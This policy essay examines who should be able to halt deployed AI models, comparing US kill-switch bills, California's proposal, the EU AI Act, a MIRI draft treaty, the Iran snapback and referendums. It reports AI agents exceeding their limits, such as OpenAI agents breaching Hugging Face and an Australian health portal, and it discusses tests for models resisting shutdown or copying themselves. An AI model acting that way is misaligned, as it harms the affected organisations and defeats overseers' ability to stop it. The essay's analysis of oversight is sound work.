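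Officials would be better prepared if they had examined the model before its release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to do this, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He also wants Congress to give CISA enough staff and money. Another bill would start a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists to CISA from laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If CISA still needs a pilot programme to recruit these specialists, it is probably not ready to make shutdown decisions on its own.

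Thierer also warns that a legal minimum can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop trying to exceed. This could happen with the required shutdown capability, particularly if CISA accepted a written plan as proof that the switch worked. The objection is weaker against emergency orders, which apply when a company's own precautions have already failed.

### California's proposal

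California has authority over many of the leading AI companies, though it is only a state government. By the State of California's own count in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. An order to one of them could cut off users far outside the state, who don't vote in its elections.

Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 and presented the resulting report on 18 November. The report recommends that the state of California, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

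Unlike H.R. 9917, the proposal would allow officials to act before an incident. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The company would have the first responsibility to contain the danger. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could use its power if the company refused to act, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that it could also do so if the company were unable to act.

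The order would stay in force while the company appealed. Otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running by filing a case. The company could still ask a judge for a temporary injunction, so a court could lift a mistaken order before deciding the whole dispute. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate. The withdrawal requirement comes closer to a restart condition than H.R. 9917 does, though a danger can stop being imminent while the fault behind it remains.

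The proposal also addresses late and incomplete evidence. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and Al Bayan reports a 24-hour limit for an imminent catastrophic risk. Independent organisations with access to the models would give the state unredacted findings. They would also regularly test the shutdown procedures to check that a model could not resist being turned off or copy itself to other servers. Those procedures would cover training runs as well as deployed agents, and the report would extend disclosure to losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. California's version is therefore more likely than H.R. 9917 to cover such an event.

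None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with it on the recommendations. Congress could also take away much of the evidence that a Californian order would depend on. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI oversight, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

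### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has powers in force to halt AI deployment. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A percentage of turnover puts more pressure on a very large company than a fixed daily sum does.

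Before making a request, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a suspected danger. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

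Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no separate test for withdrawal or recall beyond the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission has much discretion over the most severe step. A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but as in California's proposal, the measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

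The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 and is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw one. Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. This exclusion probably covers the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, but not GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

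National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, have separate powers over AI systems under Articles 79 to 83. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, Article 79 requires it to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict the system on the national market or remove it. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission has six months under Article 81 to decide whether the measure was justified. If the Commission decides that it was, the other member states must also restrict the system.

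The remaining articles deal with special cases. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as low-risk, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing safety mark. More unusually, Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act.

These procedures suit a faulty recruitment program better than an agent that is attacking a network. Authorities will also struggle to show that most high-risk systems break the Act until its main duties for those systems apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

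European regulators have used existing data protection law to halt AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data and adding an age check. One national regulator thus made a foreign developer suspend and change a service, although the trigger was privacy rather than the model's capabilities.

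### Britain and Asia

The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has moved an amendment on a halting power, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Without ministers' support, such an amendment is unlikely to become law.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is simpler than the American and European texts. The competent agency may require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company or proving that it broke a rule. But "necessary" is such a broad standard that a company has little idea what would justify an order.

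South Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for disobeying the science minister's order, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The country's older informatization act, which provides for emergency shutdown requests, suits a crisis better, but a dispute over whether the recipient had good cause to refuse could delay the shutdown.

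The argument that a government will answer to voters for how it uses the power to halt AI applies to only some governments. China's 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation, such as illegal content, or if the violation is serious. But the Chinese government does not face competitive elections, and its definition of illegal content includes political speech.

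### Where the users go

Even a well-founded order may send users to another model. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing online blocks rose. People adapted quickly, but the study does not show how many switched to a rival product and how many got around the block to keep using ChatGPT.

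How much halting one company's model helps depends on the danger. If the company's agents are attacking networks, shutting down the model that runs them ends their part in the attack, whatever its customers use next. But halting a model achieves little if the danger is that it gives out harmful instructions and three other models give out the same ones.

A government can also try to keep customers from leaving. H.R. 9917 mentions moving them to an earlier version of the same system, much as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Moving customers back works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

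National governments may be able to regulate foreign commercial models. The EU Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and China's 2023 measures provide for technical blocks on foreign services that break its rules. H.R. 9917 also does not require a covered company to be American. But a foreign rival with cheaper training or less revenue could fall below the bill's thresholds, and the U.S. government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

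Governments would find it harder to reverse the deployment of open-weight models. According to *AI kill switch bill*, an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, he said the bill as written would not affect them, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, which would limit officials' alternatives after a shutdown, but private users could still download them. Before halting a domestic model, a government would therefore need to know whether a downloadable one posed the same danger. If it did, the order would disrupt hospitals and businesses that relied on the domestic model, while anyone seeking the dangerous capability could still get it.

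## The case for international authority

A country that halts a dangerous AI system on its own may still face danger from abroad. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Australian officials could investigate and complain, but they depended on the American company that controlled the model, or on the US government, to stop it.

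A needless halt can also do damage abroad. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, foreign customers lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

A government that halts a model alone also bears most of the losses. Its companies lose customers and its hospitals lose a tool, while users move to foreign models that may have the same fault. Each government may therefore leave a model running that all of them would rather halt together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped developing advanced AI on its own, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Those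 estimates concern development, and a country that withdrew a deployed model could lose customers much faster.

An international authority could have countries halt together and let each check that the others had complied. It could also give a say to countries that use AI models but host none of the leading developers.

### What the MIRI agreement would halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building it until someone could do so safely, which they think may take decades.

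The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and listed methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

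A developer with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the prohibited amount of computation.

Little of this would reverse a deployment. Companies could keep running the models they already had, and anyone could keep using published ones. But the parties would have to power off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify, which would stop every model running on them. The treaty also raises the possibility of remote shutoffs controlled by its governing council. In both cases the trigger would be inspectors' inability to verify how the chips were being used, so a model that was plainly causing harm on well-monitored chips might stay in service.

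Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They concede that governments would need more invasive controls if a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by running. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was not a catastrophe, but a cap on new training would not have stopped it, because it was carried out by agents that OpenAI had already trained.

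Governments are also poorly equipped to control how people run models. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or tracking chip shipments. They give their lowest readiness rating, for tools that lack even working prototypes, to monitoring through special chip features and through software. An international body could therefore probably get a whole data centre switched off, but it would struggle to halt one dangerous model there while leaving a hospital's model running.

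### Who would decide and how they would check

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the monitoring agency. The agency's director-general could tighten the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

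For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the need for agreement favours caution, because a run could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. But it would also protect either country if it came under suspicion. Any party could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres.

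The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The draft would be stronger if it copied that rule too.

Routine checks would make up for some of this weakness. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and house it in a declared facility. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to tell whether the chips were training a model or running one. They could also rerun a declared job to check whether the company had described it truthfully. The two governments would continue to spy on each other, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

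Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, while anything below 100 might be quite difficult to find. A secret project would therefore have to be small. But they also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a small project could become dangerous. They would therefore prohibit some research as well, though that ban would be among the hardest parts of the treaty to enforce.

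A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, other parties could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. A nuclear-armed state might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

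They mention a more drastic option, left out of the draft, in which the United States and China install switches that let either permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Neither could then veto a halt. But it is hard to imagine either government giving its main rival the power to shut down computers that its own banks and hospitals use.

### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes that governments draft agreements anyway and leave them dormant until a crisis changes leaders' minds.

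Chatham House sets three conditions for such an agreement to work. States must settle the main obligations, the language, and the broad approach to compliance while the agreement is still a draft. The agreement must be modular so that governments can activate the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. And existing bodies must be ready to enforce it, because nobody will have time to build new ones.

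Its example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016. The draft probably sped up the final negotiation. However, the amendment reduces these gases over decades, so it provides little evidence about whether governments could activate an agreement within days.

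Governments could also agree in advance on red lines, or kinds of AI risk they will not accept. Crossing one would trigger a set response, such as reporting a threat involving AI-designed biological weapons. Chatham House wants companies to coordinate their own responses, including model shutdowns, around the same red lines. Some institutions could prepare without a new treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

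To make early drafting easier, Chatham House would let states postpone disputes over enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, which are the disputes most likely to delay a halt. It also accepts that whether governments use a draft will depend on political will at the time. A dormant agreement saves drafting time, but someone still has to bring the rules into force, and a powerful state may object.

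### The snapback on Iran

In July 2015 the United Nations Security Council found a way to take that decision in advance. Its Resolution 2231 endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States), and provided for lifting the sanctions in six earlier resolutions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Normally that would take a new resolution, with nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, and Russia or China might well have vetoed one. The drafters therefore changed what the Council would vote on:

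1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. This starts a 30-day clock. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue lifting the sanctions, and if nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto it.
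4. If the Council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to restore the sanctions on Iran, but not to block their return. The Council did not have to agree that Iran had broken the nuclear deal.

The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Although the procedure was set out in writing, 13 of the Council's 15 members disputed the United States' right to start it, mostly because it was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action.

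Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran returned to talks, gave inspectors access and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy them. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, so it failed for lack of votes, and no veto was needed. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay and got the same four votes. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

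Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European countries had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. Russia, China and Iran later declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule on 18 October. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enriched uranium. Since then, some governments have treated the sanctions as in force and others have not.

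An AI agreement could work like the Iran snapback. If a member gave notice that a model was dangerous, the host country would have to halt it unless the members voted to let it run. The thirty days that the snapback allows would be far too long while agents were attacking networks, so the halt could begin at once and the vote could follow. The restrictions would come from a dormant agreement, as they came from six earlier resolutions in Iran's case.

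There are two reasons to expect less from a snapback on AI. First, countries that accepted the return of sanctions on Iran could apply them whatever Russia and China did. If a host country refused to halt an AI model, other countries could block access from their own territory but could not switch it off. Second, Russia and China accepted the 2015 snapback when it threatened a third country, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States and China to accept one aimed at their own companies.

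### The World Health Organization's emergency power

The World Health Organization (WHO) avoids vetoes by giving the decision to one official. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern only if an extraordinary event endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The director-general must consider the affected country's information, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread, and interference with travel and trade. The affected country may object but cannot block the declaration.

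Countries use a simpler test to decide what to report. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may well spread abroad, and whether it may well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Governments could use the same test, with small changes, to decide when to report an AI incident.

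The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows the weakness of relying on one official to declare an emergency. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control, but WHO Director-General Margaret Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act and that it could damage their economies. An independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable. More than 11,000 people died in the epidemic, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

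Officials hesitated to make a declaration in 2014 because they needed the cooperation of the governments they might offend, even though no state vetoed it. Those governments were among the poorest in the world. The head of an international AI agency would have to offend Washington or Beijing, and would probably depend on them for money and evidence as well.

The panel recommended an intermediate alert level so that the WHO could warn the world earlier without declaring a full emergency. When member states amended the regulations in 2024, they instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely, overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, or are at high risk of doing so. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but the United States had already rejected them, and it left the WHO in January 2026. An AI agency would have more use for the panel's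 intermediate level, which would let it recommend throttling or restricting a model while the evidence was still uncertain.

At either level the director-general can only issue recommendations, which no country has to follow. After the Ebola declaration, nearly a quarter of member states imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for. A declaration that an AI model was dangerous could likewise lead some governments to ban it and others to do nothing.

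### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced the channel, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, in September 2026 after a summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The channel gives neither government the power to halt anything. Shortly before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

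Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal reporting rule in the United States, but Congress has not passed it.

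Even without a halting power, the channel could help a government block a foreign model or disconnect a threatened network in time. It could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, a reason Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

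The November summit, held in Shenzhen, produced little more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not explain what they were. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and cited the Chinese account for a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but it would not let either country halt the other's systems. Just before the summit, Washington had tightened controls on AI chip exports to China. The two leaders are expected to meet again in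 Miami in December.

Scher and colleagues propose six stages, with secure communication between the two governments in the second, negotiations on training limits in the third, and the treaty itself in the fourth. Under their plan, a warning channel is a reasonable early step. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

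Some employees of frontier developers want to go further. Their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for international action. But the signatories cannot commit their employers, let alone their governments, and the pacing they want would not by itself let anyone halt a deployed model.

### Vetoes, delay and the power of host countries

The snapback shows that drafters can get round a veto on paper, but the dispute that followed suggests that much still depends on powerful states accepting the result. An international body might get further by separating the finding that a model is dangerous from the order to halt it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-member board with no vetoes. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, despite opposition from Russia and China.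 An AI agency with a similar board could at least establish publicly that a model was dangerous, even if the model's host country refused to act.

Speed is a more serious problem. Chatham House itself says that multilateral forums are too slow for an emergency response. Scher and colleagues try to shorten the process by giving a party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about three days. An international body could therefore rarely order the first halt. It would be more useful in the days after, when it could ask other countries to halt models with the same fault and relieve the first country of the disadvantage of acting alone.

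The most difficult objection is that the countries hosting the developers would run the body. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could find a violation only by consensus, so it could never find against the United States or China without that country's agreement. Other countries would have no vote but would have to open their data centres to inspection, and could face sabotage or air strikes for breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, that a small council can decide faster, and that it could admit more members later. They add that countries would have a reason to join because only members could buy AI chips freely. Other governments might accept the arrangement for these reasons, but the reasons do not make it fair, and a government that considers a treaty unfair has less reason to report its own violations.

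Countries that host no frontier developer could cooperate without waiting for the two powers. Chatham House thinks the most feasible first step is to form rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. These countries could also agree in advance to suspend a model in all their markets if their experts found it dangerous. The European Commission can already seek a model's withdrawal from a market of 27 countries. A larger bloc of customers could make it expensive for a developer to leave a fault unrepaired, but it could not stop an agent running on a server outside its members' territory.

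## The case for the public

The case for the public is that people should be able to undo the changes AI makes to their work and institutions, and that nobody else can consent to those changes for them. Companies and officials would both be deciding on other people's behalf. When a school district replaces its tutors with a chatbot, or a welfare office lets a program assess claims, it usually hasn't asked the pupils or the claimants.

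A company that supplies an AI system to a welfare office plainly can't speak for the claimants, because its contract is with the office, not with them. An official has more right to speak for them, because voters can remove the government that appointed the official. But most people voted on other issues, often before the system existed, and the official may gain from the change. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a ministry that comes to need fewer people will also have less reason to protect anyone's ability to return to the old system.

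The people affected also learn things that tests before release can't show, such as what happens to a profession after five years of working with a model. And a town's residents might be more willing to try AI in their schools if they knew they could end the trial.

However, the public includes groups with different interests. A majority could vote to withdraw a model that describes the street to blind people. A national electorate could also outvote the few hundred workers whose shifts a program sets. The argument from consent supports giving the decision to the people affected, who may be a whole country or one workforce.

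The public can act through four routes.

| Route | Who decides | What it can halt | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Any use within the law's reach | Months or years |
| Referendum | Voters | Usually a law that permits or funds a use | Several months or more |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Nothing directly, since it normally only advises | Several months |
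| Refusal | Workers or users | Their own part in the system | Immediate |

### What Americans tell pollsters

Many Americans want AI development to slow down, but that is not the same as wanting to lose a system they already use.

Politico commissioned a poll just after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Pausing development was favoured by 48% and continuing by 31%, while 22% did not know. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the choice as between pausing because AI is already advanced enough and continuing because of its potential benefits. Pausing had more support than continuing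 among both Harris voters (58% to 28%) and Trump voters (44% to 40%).

Those answers did not include slowing development. A poll published the same week in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so some of Politico's 48% may have chosen a pause because it was the only cautious answer available.

Americans agree less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% said the tech industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A month later, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Yet in March, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government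 was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In an AP-NORC poll that October, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People want more regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate well. This could equally be a reason to give the public a direct say or to set up an independent regulator.

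It is also hard to know how attentive voters would be. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The survey was conducted before the Hugging Face breach. Judging by NBC's exit poll in November, concern has probably become more urgent since, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

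### The Sanders-Casar bill

Voters normally turn such concerns into law through their representatives. The most drastic attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.

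The bill mostly regulates AI before deployment, but parts of it would apply to models already in use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, says that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and a company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

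"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. Whether he is right depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A commercial model that equalled people at a broad range of office work might meet the first definition but not the second. If the first applied, the department would have to destroy the model even if many people wanted to keep it.

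Sanders complains that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. His bill would give the public little more input. Under the bill as summarized, a cabinet department with a board of expert advisers would make the decisions, and the summary doesn't mention a vote, a petition or a seat for workers. The bill is another proposal for government authority, though it has more popular backing than most.

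The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill's sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers, and Democrats have since done so. But like the kill-switch bills, it will soon lapse, and President Trump, who says he wants to encourage superintelligence, is unlikely to sign a new version.

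### Binding votes on data centres

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a binding measure that requires the city to get their approval before it creates a large tax-financing district. This kind of financing had helped pay for a large data-centre campus that developers were already building there for OpenAI and Oracle. The measure did not undo that project.

Such votes have wide support. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of Americans, across party lines, favoured limits on new data centres. In March Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), that would stop construction until Congress passes AI safeguards.

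A town that blocks a data centre doesn't halt any model, because the developer can run it elsewhere. Residents get a vote on the building because local governments control land use and tax incentives. If they object to AI in their schools or workplaces, that vote is a poor substitute for a vote on whether AI is used there.

### Italy's abrogative referendum

Italian voters can repeal a national law by referendum. Under Article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a vote on repealing all or part of a law. Campaigners have three months to collect the signatures. The Court of Cassation checks them, and the Constitutional Court decides whether the question is admissible. Referendums cannot repeal tax or budget laws, amnesties, pardons or laws that ratify treaties, and the Constitutional Court has also rejected questions that would have put Italy in breach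 of EU law. A petition filed by the end of September normally leads to a vote the following spring.

The repeal succeeds if more than half of the electorate votes and most of the valid votes favor it. This quorum can give opponents a perverse incentive not to vote. Suppose 40% of the electorate would vote for repeal and 20% against. If everyone in both groups votes, turnout is 60% and the repeal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 40% and the law survives.

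Italians voted on 77 such questions between 1974 and June 2025, and 38 failed because turnout fell short of the quorum. Of the 39 questions since 1997, only the four in June 2011 reached the quorum.

On 8 and 9 June 2025 Italians voted in five more referendums, four about employment law and one about how long foreigners must live in Italy before applying for citizenship. Nearly nine in ten voters supported the employment changes, and about two-thirds supported the citizenship change. All five failed because turnout was only about 30%. The governing parties had encouraged people to abstain, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to her polling station but did not take a ballot.

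A referendum can reverse a technology's deployment when turnout is high enough. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted by large majorities for three proposals to limit nuclear power. The proposals removed the government's power to overrule local objections to a site, ended payments to municipalities that hosted plants, and withdrew the state electricity company's permission to join nuclear projects abroad. Although none of them ordered a reactor to close, the government treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. In 2011, voters blocked a later government's plan to build new ones.

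An Italian-style referendum on AI could only repeal an existing national law, such as a statute that let a ministry use a program to assess benefit claims. It could not repeal the EU AI Act or order a company to withdraw a chatbot whose sale needed no special permission. The method therefore suits AI in public services much better than AI that people and businesses buy for themselves.

### The Swiss optional referendum

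Switzerland lets voters step in earlier. After parliament passes a law, citizens can force a vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its official publication. Eight cantons can also demand a vote. The law can't take effect during those 100 days, or before the vote if there is one. A simple majority decides, and there is no minimum turnout, so neither side gains by abstaining.

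In March 2021 about 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identity under which private companies would have issued the credentials. The defeat led the government to rewrite the law so that the state would issue them, and 50.4% of voters accepted the new version in September 2025.

No one had started to use the system, so this was not a reversal. The advantage of the Swiss procedure is that voters decide before any office has dismissed its staff or reorganised its work around the technology, but this also means they must judge the system before they have any experience of it.

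Swiss rules on urgent laws offer a compromise. Parliament can put an urgent law into effect at once, but if enough citizens demand a vote, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters approve it by then. A similar sunset clause could let a public agency start using an AI system immediately but require a vote to keep using it.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. Ireland convened one in 2016, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion and recommended replacing the constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee then considered the question, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

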